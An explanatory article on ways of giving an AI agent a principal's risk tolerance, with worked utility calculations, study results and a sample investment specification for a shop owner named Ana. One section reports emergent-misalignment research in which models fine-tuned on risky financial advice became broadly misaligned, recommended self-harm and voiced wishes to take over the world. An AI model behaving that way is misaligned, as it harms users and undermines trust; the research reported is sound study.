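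A developer can put the utility function in a separate program called an optimizer, in the agent's prompt or in the model's weights. If the function is in an optimizer, the language model reads the supplier's offer, works out the possible outcomes and estimates their probabilities. The optimizer then calculates the scores and returns the best option.

This division suits models' strengths. *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 9,500 multiple-choice questions about portfolios. GPT was the most accurate when the goal was a single measure of risk, such as the lowest variance. The models had more difficulty with the Sharpe ratio, which divides excess return by volatility and so requires weighing the two against each other. Expected utility requires the same kind of trade-off, but a few lines of code can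 calculate it without error.

An optimizer also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the agent pays the supplier in advance and the supplier fails, Ana can look up the probability the agent used and judge whether the estimate was unreasonable or she was unlucky. She can also update her risk tolerance by changing one number.

Before an optimizer can be used, someone must turn the decision into outcomes, probabilities and amounts. This is easy for a portfolio, possible for a supplier's discount, and much harder for an email that might offend a customer. Some designs instead let the model decide and use software only for the steps before or after. In *MemTrial* (2026), an investor's profile consists of γ plus a maximum share of risky assets and a minimum share of defensive ones. The model proposes a portfolio, and software corrects it if it breaks either limit.

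### Putting a number or examples in the prompt

Writing "your relative risk aversion is 3" in the prompt is simpler, but the model then has to interpret the number and apply it correctly. *InvestAlign* (2025) helps by explaining its risk coefficient with a bet. Its prompt states the probability of winning $20 that would make the bet worth as much to the investor as a sure $6.

However, the explanation in the prompt describes a cautious investor as optimistic and "willing to take on some risk". At a probability of 30%, the bet is worth $6 on average, so an investor who needs a higher probability is cautious. The number and the words imply opposite attitudes to risk, and a model could follow either. Ana should check any such explanation by working through one example.

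The effect of a description without a number is even harder to control. Wang and colleagues wrote five cautious prompts, including one about a retiree who cannot afford any losses, and five aggressive ones, including one about a venture capitalist looking for a hundredfold gain. On the 13-question test, where scores run from 13 to 47, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.6 with neutral prompts, 14.7 with cautious ones and 42.2 with aggressive ones. The version without instruction training shifted less, from 27.8 with neutral prompts to 21.4 with cautious ones and 31.2 with aggressive ones. The prompts reliably moved the score in the intended direction, but a developer who wanted a score of 30 could not have known which words would produce it.

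Wang and colleagues then chose a utility function, used it to choose between pairs of lotteries, and put up to 40 of those choices in the prompt as examples. The models had to choose between new pairs in the same way. They did no better with 40 examples than with none, and different prompts didn't help.

These models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones can learn from examples. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two of a person's own choices helped Claude Opus 4.5 as much as written instructions did. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude with simulated customers. Each customer divided a budget between two assets. Only one would pay off, and each was equally likely to be that one. After seeing five such decisions, GPT-5 recommended allocations within 5% of the best one for a typical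 customer. Seeing another 120 decisions did not improve its recommendations.

Model size may not be the only reason the results differ. Dividing a budget reveals more about a customer than choosing between A and B, and the simulated customers never made mistakes in their choices, while Wang and colleagues deliberately included some. Still, the failure with 40 examples is a poor guide to what current models can do.

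GPT-5 also mostly missed that some customers were averse to disappointment, meaning that they gave the worse outcome more than its fair weight of one half. With long histories, it drifted toward buying equal amounts of both assets for these customers, whatever the prices. After a single example, it sometimes put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset, which nobody should do when the cheaper one pays the same with the same probability. Claude and three standard machine-learning methods learned both traits for most types of customer. A developer could therefore have extracted this information from the choices with ordinary code.

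Developers should use large stakes when checking which utility function an agent has picked up. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) found that models often treat a lottery with a $10 prize as a math problem and pick the option with the higher average payoff, even if they are cautious elsewhere. Differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more.

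### Training the function into the model

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that it makes the desired choices without any instruction. Wang and colleagues did this with six target functions and two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the answer the target function selects. Direct preference optimization also uses the rejected answer, adjusting the weights to make the selected answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model.

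Models trained with supervised fine-tuning matched 58% to 97% of new choices, depending on the model and the target. Those trained with direct preference optimization matched 85% to 98%. For each target, the table gives the range for direct preference optimization across the six models. "Best possible" is the match rate of the target function itself, which is below 100% because the choices included slips.

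| Target function | Two options | Best possible | Four options | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 85–92% | 94% | 73–79% | 86% |
| γ = 0.71 | 86–94% | 97% | 77–83% | 92% |
| γ = −5 (seeks risk) | 94–98% | 99.9% | 79–86% | 99.6% |
| Same dollar risk at any wealth, mild caution | 88–96% | 99% | 76–90% | 96% |
| Same dollar risk at any wealth, strong caution | 86–92% | 99% | 81–94% | 96% |
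| Prospect theory | 85–93% | 95% | 71–79% | 84% |

With four options instead of two, the match rate fell to between 71% and 94%. Random guessing would match 25% of the time, so the models had clearly learned something that carried over. But the high rates don't prove that they learned the exact value of γ. In many of the pairs, both lotteries had the same average, and nearly any cautious person would choose the less variable one. A model could do well on those pairs without distinguishing a γ of 1 from a γ of 0.71.

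Buchanan and Foster tested whether a model can learn an exact level of risk aversion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to score each portfolio by its return minus a risk penalty whose size they set in advance, then estimated the penalty from the model's choices on new pairs. The estimate was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001. They report that both targets lie within the margin of error, but by their own standard errors, both are just outside it. The misses were still small, at about 1% and 13%.

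A penalty of 0.0045 converts roughly to a γ of 0.9. Buchanan and Foster measured 12 models before any fine-tuning. All were cautious, with values equivalent to a γ between about 0.6 and 2.3, but all would take more risk than Ana wants. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so an agent that thinks before it acts might behave differently.

The trained preference doesn't extend far beyond money. Wang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a questionnaire about different kinds of risk. The models' answers about money differed clearly according to the utility function they had learned, but their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life differed much less. Ana therefore couldn't rely on a model trained with lotteries to book her flights. This might even be an advantage, since one can't infer much about her tolerance for health risks from her tolerance for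 losing money.

Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, and the developer must repeat it for each new model and whenever Ana changes her mind. A steering vector, which shifts a model's internal activity while it runs, is easier to adjust. With either method, Ana can't read her γ in the agent's settings. The optimizer is the better choice for decisions that can be reduced to amounts and probabilities.

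### When one γ can't describe a person

All of this assumes that a utility function of wealth can describe how Ana chooses. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this assumption has absurd consequences for people who are cautious with small sums. Many people would refuse an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100. If Ana would refuse it however rich she was, and she maximizes expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, even a billion dollars.

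The first refusal means that the next $110 is worth less to her than the last $100. A dollar at the top of that range is then worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. The range is $210 wide, and the same argument applies at every level of wealth, so each further $210 of wealth reduces the value of a dollar by at least another eleventh. Once she is $10,500 richer, a further dollar is worth less to her than a cent is now, so even enormous gains add little utility.

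An agent that took her refusal at face value would make the same error. For someone with $100,000, refusing that bet implies a γ of about 91, and an agent using that value would put 1.4% of her savings in stocks. Someone who always refused an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining any amount, however large. These absurd results no longer follow if people judge a small bet by the gain or loss itself instead of by their total wealth. This is another reason to ask Ana about sums as large as the ones the agent will handle.

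Another problem for expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked people in 1953 to choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Bet | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | – |
| D | 90% | – | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. But moving from A to B and moving from C to D both mean giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. A person with any utility function must therefore make both exchanges or refuse both.

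Buchak's theory allows the usual answers because it gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If someone values $5 million twice as much as $1 million and squares those chances, A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.99, so she prefers A. C scores 0.11² ≈ 0.012 and D scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so she prefers D.

Squaring the probabilities can also reverse the decision on a simple bet. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin toss that pays 200 on heads and costs 100 on tails. The worst outcome is −100, and heads improves on it by 300, so the expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50. If the probability of heads is squared, the value becomes −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, and someone who weighs probabilities this way refuses the bet. The economist Paul Samuelson offered this bet to a colleague, who refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred.

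Ana's original answer doesn't show whether she has this kind of caution or the kind that γ measures. She was indifferent to an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $12,500. Someone with her wealth and a γ of 3 would give that answer, but so would someone who values every dollar equally and raises the probability of winning to the power of 1.38. Their answers would differ on a smaller bet, such as an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $125. The person with a γ of 3 would gladly accept it, because the sums are tiny compared with her wealth, while the other would still be indifferent. The developer should ask Ana about both sizes of bet before deciding which formula to fit.

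Prospect theory makes a different change, judging outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. In one experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people were indifferent between nothing and a bet with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. They were also indifferent between losing 100 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 200. They were willing to give up 30 in expected value to avoid risk in the first case, and 60 to take it in the second.

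It is doubtful that an agent should copy that pattern, because a person who sees both choices side by side may not stand by them. Economists also disagree about how well prospect theory describes people. Harrison and Swarthout found that its best-known version explained their laboratory data poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against treating any of these theories as the truth about a user. In practice, the developer can test the formulas for Ana's agent by checking which one best predicts the set-aside choices.

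### Acting before the answer is certain

After four answers, the chance that Ana's γ is 3 was only 33% in the table above. A Bayesian method keeps the chance of each possible γ instead of keeping only the best fit. Wang and colleagues fitted their functions this way, partly because the result shows how uncertain each parameter is. If the agent chooses the share in stocks that does best on average, weighting each γ by its chance, it holds 35% instead of 41% because γ might be high.

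The list also shows which question to ask next. Asking about a possible loss of $5,000 would reveal almost nothing, since even a person with a γ of 6 would accept it 97% of the time. Asking about $13,000 is much more informative. If Ana accepts, the chance that her γ is 5 or 6 falls from 19% to 3%. If she refuses, the chance that it is 1 or 2 falls from 17% to 7%. Buchanan and Foster describe the same approach for measuring models, in which a rough estimate is used to choose the pairs that will sharpen it most.

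Some developers may not want to assign probabilities to values of γ at all. Minimax regret needs only a range. For each possible portfolio, the agent calculates how much Ana would lose compared with the best portfolio for her true γ, in the worst case. It then picks the portfolio with the smallest worst case. If her γ lies between 2 and 6, the results are:

| Share in stocks | Largest possible cost per year |
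|---|---|
| 21% | $549 |
| 36% | $220 |
| 41% | $412 |
| 62% | $1,646 |

The agent should hold 36%. It can also use the largest possible cost to decide whether another question is worth Ana's time. If it asks whether she would accept a bet with even chances of gaining $20,000 and losing $12,500, her answer shows whether her γ is above or below 3. Either way, the agent can choose a new portfolio that costs her at most $71 a year. After one or two more questions, further questions would not be worth her time.

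This method treats every answer as correct, so one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true value. The Bayesian method recovers from mistakes but needs a reasonable estimate of how often Ana makes them.

A language model can make such questions easier to answer by turning "an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $13,000" into a decision about Ana's shop. It can also follow up if she says her answer depends on something. But a model that invents its own questions may ask interesting ones that hardly narrow the range. It is sensible to have ordinary code track the probabilities and select the question, and have the model put it into words. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) proposed combining the two approaches.

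The agent also needs a rule for when it is still unsure. Kim and colleagues recommend checking whether its advice changes when the prompt changes slightly or the history gets longer. If the advice changes, the agent should ask the principal for more choices or fall back on a cautious recommendation.

### Showing Ana what she would be agreeing to

The main disadvantage of a utility function compared with a mandate is that Ana can't easily read and correct it. But the function implies a choice for every gamble, so the developer can show her some of those choices and ask whether she agrees. The table compares three values of γ for someone with $100,000.

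| Decision | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 62% | 41% | 25% |
| Pay the supplier in advance if the chance of failure is below | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| Most she would pay to insure against a 2% chance of losing $50,000 | $1,960 | $2,870 | $6,350 |

The three values give nearly the same result for the supplier's offer, so the agent's choice will usually depend on its estimate of the chance of failure. They give very different results for the insurance, which is also a useful test because Ana's earlier answers were all about even chances, and the function is now being used to predict her preference about a small chance of a large loss.

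The examples should include real decisions as well as gambles. Fish and colleagues asked 254 people to describe risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to change careers, and to choose between bolder and more cautious advice. Their choices between lotteries with $10 prizes didn't predict which advice they preferred, but their answers to a questionnaire about risky activities did. An agent whose utility function fits Ana's gambles perfectly might still give her the wrong advice about opening a second shop.

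If Ana says she would pay at most $1,500 for the insurance, that answer fits a γ of about 1.25, while her answers about even gambles fit a γ of 3. An average of the two values would fit neither. The developer should show her the conflicting answers together and ask which she wants to change. If she stands by all of them, the formula is wrong for her, and the agent needs a different one.

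## Which formats hold up under new conditions

Ana set up her agent mostly for decisions about her savings and supplies for the shop, but sooner or later it will face others. The sums may be larger, or the decision may be about something other than money. A supplier may propose a kind of deal that nobody listed. Markets or Ana's life may change. The agent may also have to deal with people who react to what it does. The table shows what an agent would probably do in each case, depending on the format used to convey risk tolerance.

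| What changes | Label | Mandate | Numeric limits | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger stakes | Grows more careful at the model's own pace | Follows Ana's reasons, if they still apply | Hits dollar caps sooner, but lets percentages grow with the account | Scales up by formula |
| Another domain | Keeps the word and guesses the amount | Keeps Ana's priorities | Usually has no limit to apply | Can't score outcomes that have no price |
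| New kind of action | Guesses | Judges by purpose, or asks | Stops only if unlisted actions need approval | Ranks it, given outcomes and probabilities |
| Changed markets | Guesses whether to react | Follows the plan, or asks | Keeps the old bounds | Recalculates from its new estimates |
| Changed circumstances of the principal | Carries on | Asks, if Ana listed her assumptions | Carries on | Adjusts to new wealth, but misses a new bill |
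| Strategic players | May be cautious where caution is useless | Follows any stated price and reasons | Stops at the maximum price | Does well if it predicts the others well |

Most of these entries follow from how the formats work, and only some have experimental support. None of the studies cited here tests all four formats with the same agent on the same new cases.

### When volatility doubles

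A change in the market is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose stocks have a volatility of 18% and earn 4% a year more than safe bonds. Ana could tell the agent to hold at most 41% in stocks, to keep the portfolio's volatility at or below 7.4%, or to maximize her utility with a γ of 3. If the agent holds as much in stocks as the limits allow, all three instructions produce the same portfolio, because 41% × 18% is about 7.4% and Merton's formula gives 41% for a γ of 3, so even years of testing in this market would not reveal a difference between them.

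Then volatility doubles to 36%.

| Instruction | Share in stocks | Volatility of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| At most 41% in stocks | 41% | 14.8% |
| Volatility of at most 7.4% | 21% | 7.4% |
| γ = 3 | 10% | 3.7% |

The agent with the utility function sells the most because its penalty for risk depends on variance, which quadruples when volatility doubles. Its portfolio ends up with half the volatility Ana accepted before.

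But the 10% figure depends on stocks still earning only 4% more than bonds, and investors may demand more in a turbulent market. If the difference rises to 8%, the same γ of 3 gives 21%, as the volatility cap does. If the difference rises to 16%, that γ gives 41% again. So each of the two limits gives the right portfolio under one belief about returns. The table shows how much each portfolio would cost Ana per year on her $100,000, compared with the best one for her.

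| Extra return on stocks | Hold 41% | Hold 21% | Hold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,852 | $206 | $0 |
| 8% | $823 | $0 | $206 |
| 16% | $0 | $823 | $1,852 |

How well a utility function works depends on the agent's beliefs about volatility and expected return. Changes in volatility show up in prices within weeks, but expected return is very hard to measure even over decades. An agent that updates only its volatility estimate can do as badly as one that ignores the change altogether. The volatility cap has the smallest worst-case loss of the three. An agent that treated the expected return as unknown could reduce the worst case further by holding about 26%, which costs Ana at most $463 under any of these beliefs.

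Ana's mandate calls for 52% in stocks and requires the agent to ask her if it estimates more than a 5% chance of losing over $10,000 in a year. With volatility at 36% and returns that follow a bell curve, that chance is about 21% if stocks earn 4% more than bonds and 13% if they earn 16% more. The agent has to ask her in either case, whereas a label such as "moderate investor" would give it no reason to take any particular action.

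### Larger stakes

A developer might test Ana's agent with $1,000 before trusting it with $100,000. The test is fair only if the agent treats large sums the same way as small ones. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with equal chances of paying 50% or 150% of an average amount, and varied that average from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the average.

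| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average throughout. If the prizes were the only wealth counted, the change from 5% to 15% would correspond to γ rising from about 0.4 to 1.1. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model with a little money, hands over the whole fund and then loses millions because the model is unexpectedly cautious.

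An agent can reasonably become more cautious as the sums grow. With $100,000 and a γ of 3, Ana would give up almost none of the average value of the $10 gamble to avoid the risk, but 3.4% if the average were $10,000 and 18% if it were $100,000. The models' caution, however, grew at a rate unrelated to any principal's wealth. A utility function of wealth would set the right rate for Ana, while a label would leave the rate up to the model.

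Practice money is also a poor substitute for real money. When a human's tokens became worth $10 each, Gemini 3.8 Flash's valuation of a ten-token gamble fell by 0.67 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's valuation did not change.

Utility functions can also be unreliable for large sums, because formulas that fit every answer Ana has given can still give different results for the next question. Her answer about the $20,000 gamble fits a γ of 3, but it fits the other common formula equally well, in which the dollar amount she would risk doesn't depend on her wealth. If she then inherited $900,000, an agent using the first formula would risk about $125,000 for an even chance of gaining $200,000, while an agent using the second would risk about $23,500.

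Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) chose the constant-dollar formula in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* because they wanted AI systems that would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating with people than gamble on seizing more. With their setting, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $38, and a 50% chance of $1 million is worth only $69. That may be a good way for an AI to value its own resources, but an agent that managed Ana's savings this way would be useless to her.

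### When Ana's own circumstances change

Suppose Ana learns of the $90,000 bill from the earlier examples while the agent holds 41% of her $100,000 in stocks. Neither the stock cap nor a γ applied to the whole account would make the agent sell. If the agent applied the same γ only to the $10,000 she can spare, it would keep about $4,100 in stocks.

To make that correction, the agent has to know about the bill. Ana can list her assumptions in the mandate and also state the consequence: "If I have less than $90,000 on June 1, I will lose the house." Mikaelson and colleagues found some support for this kind of wording. Changes to the prompt barely affected the models' choices in a few scenarios with a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Similar changes shifted the certainty equivalent several times as far in scenarios where the bad outcome was just a lower number,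 such as less revenue or fewer trips. They suggest that a stated threshold gives the model one defensible rule to apply, whereas without one it has to decide each time whether the situation calls for restraint.

### Does Ana have one tolerance to carry over?

An agent that books flights with a tolerance it learned from Ana's investments assumes that she has the same attitude to risk in both. Researchers disagree about how consistent people's attitudes to risk are across different areas of life. In the German survey, Dohmen and colleagues found that a single factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's answers about these areas. This adds little to the correlation of about 0.5 between those answers, because if six answers all correlate with one another at 0.5, their strongest common factor must explain (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 58%, of the variation.

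The psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz argued the opposite in 2002. In their research, the same person could be bold in one area and timid in another. The differences seemed to come more from how people judged the benefits and dangers of each activity than from how they felt about the danger they perceived. On this account, Ana might have a single attitude to risk but believe that shares are dangerous and short connections are safe. The agent should then keep her attitude and use better estimates of the dangers.

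A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions. Suppose Ana is more cautious with money than 84% of people. If caution with money and caution about driving both follow a bell curve, the best guess is that she is somewhat more cautious than average about driving too, but there is a 28% chance that she is bolder than average.

Some of those exceptions are measurement error. The question about financial risk in Basel and Berlin had a retest correlation of only 0.57. If the German answers were equally noisy, two of them could hardly correlate above 0.57 even if they measured the same attitude. Correcting the observed correlation of about 0.5 for that noise gives a correlation between the attitudes of about 0.5/0.57, or 0.88. That is probably too high, because people answered the German questions in one sitting, and someone who tends to give high numbers does so on every question. The true correlation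 could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.88. Ana's tolerance for financial risk is therefore a reasonable first guess at her tolerance for risk when travelling, but a single question about missed flights would be more informative.

### What models carry over

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) also looked for a general attitude to risk inside a small language model, Gemma-2-9B. They had the model choose between two gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100, then paired the gamble it chose with a new random one. After 3,000 choices, the chosen gambles showed the model's preferences. They then found the internal activity that best matched these preferences and turned it into a steering vector.

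Adding the vector made the model take more risk in four well-known choices between gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made the model take less. The vector also changed how dangerous the model rated 150 real-world activities, including bungee jumping and betting on horses, and how it wrote about them. A vector built from lists of words for risk and safety had little effect on the model's choices.

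The preference carried over, but a developer could not have set it once and relied on it, because steering worked best near the end of the model's 42 layers for choices and at layer 8 for ratings. The effect also went further than most principals would want. With the bolder setting, the model called the theft of a cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. With the cautious one, it said only that the theft was unethical. Ana may want bolder investments without wanting an agent that is more relaxed about theft or that underrates the danger of its own actions.

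*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much less transfer between actions. It tested four small open models on two games, one in which the player turns over cards and one in which the player pumps up a balloon. Each card or pump earns more, until a bad card or a burst wipes out the gain. Vectors built from a model's own choices in one game strongly changed its play in that game, but had only 7% of that effect in the other.

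Vectors built from descriptions of bold or careful people reliably changed how the models answered questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but changed how they played in none of 40. An agent that describes itself as cautious may therefore still gamble. By combining vectors, Kocielnik and colleagues pushed a model's answers and actions in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

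The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the distant tasks in the first were ratings and written comments, which resemble questionnaire answers more than bets. Neither study shows that a preference learned from lotteries carries over to very different actions. Steering for other purposes has similar limits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) found that vectors for writing style could weaken on new writing tasks, and that combining several vectors weakened all of them. A developer who gave Ana separate vectors for money, travel and health might run into the same problem.

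### Auctions where caution doesn't help

Suppose Ana's agent bids for a used oven that is worth $1,000 to her. The bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the agent bids $800 and the best rival bids $900, Ana loses an oven she could have bought for $900. If the best rival bids $700, she pays $700 whether the agent bids $800 or $1,000. A lower bid never reduces the price she pays, so the agent should bid $1,000 however cautious Ana is.

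In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested models in this kind of auction, with items worth up to $49. They told four older models, including GPT-4o, to be risk-averse, and explained that such a bidder would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. Although the instruction was clear and included a number, as a well-anchored label should, the models' average bid dropped from $2.67 below the item's value to $4.71 below it. An instruction to seek risk led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 too much on average, though the other models reacted less.

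The same happened when the models ranked schools under a procedure that never penalizes an honest ranking. They put 4.2% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order without a risk instruction, and about 19% with the cautious instruction. Under these rules, a rejection only passes the application on to the next choice, so putting a less popular school first doesn't protect a cautious student, though it may feel safer.

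The cautious instruction made bids worse in all four models, but the effect was not statistically significant in a stricter test that treated each model as one observation. With only four observations, that test had little power to detect an effect. The bold instruction had no reliable effect on the average size of the errors. Newer models, including GPT-5, bid within a few cents of the item's value on average in the same auction, but Zhu and colleagues report results for the risk instructions only for the older models.

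In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, caution does matter, but it should make the agent bid more. Suppose the oven is worth $1,000 to the buyer, and the best rival bid is equally likely to be any amount up to $1,000. A bid of $500 earns the most on average, because it wins half the time and gains $500. A cautious buyer who values each gain at its square root should bid about $667, accepting a smaller gain for a better chance of winning the oven. An agent that takes "cautious" to mean "bid low" is wrong in both auctions.

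An optimizer with Ana's utility function would bid correctly in both auctions if it were given the rules and, for the second auction, a reasonable estimate of the rivals' bids. A limit of $1,000 would keep the agent from overpaying in either auction but wouldn't stop it from bidding too little. For a model that works from instructions, explaining the rules may help more than describing the principal. When Zhu and colleagues explained that the bid determines who wins but not what the winner pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95.

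### When training spreads too far

Fine-tuning can change much more than an agent's attitude to money. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking choices, and the models, when asked, described their own approach to lotteries as risk-seeking. A principal might welcome that, since the agent describes itself honestly.

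Training on risky financial advice has had much worse effects. The training data in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) pair questions about money with subtly dangerous answers, such as investing an emergency fund in volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56% to 46%. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training produces harmful behavior on unrelated subjects. Models trained on similar data from Turner and colleagues (2025) have recommended self-harm and said they wanted to take over the world.

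The effect does not always occur. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on half harmful advice (about finance, medicine or extreme sports) and half ordinary conversation. Only one, a model trained on the financial advice, became noticeably misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and that the kind of misbehavior depends on the data.

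It matters to Ana whether risk or bad advice causes the misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance or personal finance, so bad advice is enough even without financial risk. A bold investor's own choices between lotteries harm nobody, and the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on such choices changed less on questions about health and ethics than on questions about money. This makes it less likely that training a model to copy a bold principal would misalign it, but a risk questionnaire can't rule that out.

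Training a model to be cautious can have side effects too. When Dhoot and colleagues did this, all four of their models shifted toward immediate rewards, while their general knowledge hardly changed. An agent with that preference would be a bad match for someone saving for a house ten years away.

### A described character or worked examples

The experiments by Dhoot and colleagues also come closest to comparing formats. The researchers taught Qwen and Gemma models the same target attitude in two ways. Some models learned from a description of 8 to 13 statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the formula. Each of these models learned by imitating a copy of itself that had the description in its prompt. Other models learned from worked choices between small gambles, much as Wang and colleagues' models did.

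Training on descriptions and training on examples worked about equally well when the stakes were larger but the question format was familiar. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work, replacing probabilities with words such as "likely", having the model act through a software tool, or asking it to divide a budget without a list of options. For the two Qwen models, the best version trained on a description made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on examples. When dividing a budget without a list of options, the models trained on examples often put all of it into the gamble. But for the Gemma models, examples worked at least as well as descriptions, and the larger Gemma model trained on a description was too cautious whenever the choice was close.

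The Qwen result probably overstates the advantage of descriptions somewhat, because it compares the best of 12 versions with one version of each alternative. The attitude also concerned the AI's own resources, and it carried over only weakly to a user's money, which is the case Ana cares about. No one tested numeric limits or an optimizer outside the model. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn the format of its examples along with the preference. They also suggest that statements about character work better than rules for particular situations, since rewriting the rules as statements helped all four models. Adding worked examples to the description usually didn't help.

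### A deal that nobody listed

Even without a direct comparison, we can work out what each format offers an agent in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose an online marketplace that sells Ana's products offers her $300 off its fees if it can hold back $15,000 of her sales revenue for a month, and nobody anticipated such an offer when setting up her agent. If the marketplace goes bankrupt during that month, she loses the $15,000.

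An agent told to be "cautious" might refuse the deal because of the possible loss, or accept it because the marketplace is large and well known. A $10,000 cap on trades doesn't apply because the agent isn't buying anything, but a rule requiring Ana's approval for unlisted actions would stop the agent from accepting on its own. Ana's statement that she would rather pay full price than lose money if a supplier fails covers the deal almost exactly, even though a marketplace is not a supplier.

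Under the utility function, with $100,000 and a γ of 3, Ana should accept if the chance of bankruptcy within the month is below about 1.5%. To apply that threshold, the agent would have to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance for a company that has never gone bankrupt.

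## Combining the formats and testing the agent

Ana can combine several formats. Her broker can enforce limits regardless of what the agent believes, a utility function can rank the options within those limits, and she can use a mandate to explain what the money is for. She also has to decide when the agent should consult her and which instruction takes priority if two conflict.

### Which instruction wins

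Hard limits should have the highest priority, and they belong in software that the agent can't change. The mandate should come next, and the utility function should settle any choices they leave open.

The formats are ranked in this order because of how each can fail. A utility function depends on estimates of returns and probabilities, so the agent may calculate a precise score from a bad guess. The mandate can supply facts that the function leaves out, such as a bill due next month. The agent may also misread the mandate, but the broker's software will still block a $50,000 trade.

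Conflicts between the mandate and the function can also reveal mistakes in the instructions. Ana wrote that she would rather pay full price than lose money if a supplier fails. Taken literally, this rules out every advance payment. But her γ of 3 implies that she should take the 20% discount if the chance of failure is below 15%. If the chance is 5%, refusing costs her the equivalent of about $2,640 on that order. The agent should follow the mandate and refuse, but tell her about the conflict, because she probably didn't mean the sentence so strictly.

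A new order from Ana should override the mandate and the function but not the limits, which she has to change herself with the broker. If the market crashes and she tells the agent to sell everything, it can remind her once of what she wrote in calmer times and then obey.

If a principal won't answer enough questions to fit a utility function, the agent can use a label anchored to a gamble or a maximum loss instead.

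### Ana's specification

Ana's second draft fixed the share in stocks at 52%, which suits a γ of 3 if volatility is 16%. The version below instead states γ and the market assumptions so that an optimizer can calculate the share. It assumes volatility of 18%, which gives a share of 41%.

> **Limits (my broker and bank enforce these):** Buy only the worldwide stock fund and the safe bond fund. Never borrow. Never buy stocks if that would take them above 50% of the account. Trade at most $10,000 at a time and $20,000 a week without my approval. Send money only to my own bank account. For the shop, spend at most $800 a day from a separate account, unless I approve more.
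>
> **Mandate:** My $100,000 is for a house I hope to buy between 2035 and 2038. I would rather buy a smaller house than none. Keep $10,000 where I can get it within five days, and set aside the money for any known bill before you calculate anything. From January 2032, lower the target for stocks in equal monthly steps until it reaches zero in January 2035. Pay a supplier in advance only if you put the chance of failure below 10%. Never tell a supplier or customer anything false, even to get a better price.
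>
> **Trade-offs:** For everything else, run the optimizer with γ = 3. Assume that stocks return four percentage points a year more than bonds, with a volatility of 18%. Trade back to the target if stocks drift more than five points from it, even after a crash.
>
> **Questions:** Look in my records first. For a new kind of decision, ask if the best choice differs between γ = 2 and γ = 5 and a mistake could cost me more than $100. Also ask if something I wrote here is no longer true, or if an offer fits none of these instructions. Ask at most three optional questions a month, not counting requests for approval. Ask how I feel about risk every January and July, not whenever prices fall. If I don't reply within a day, make no new investments and place the shop's usual order.
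>
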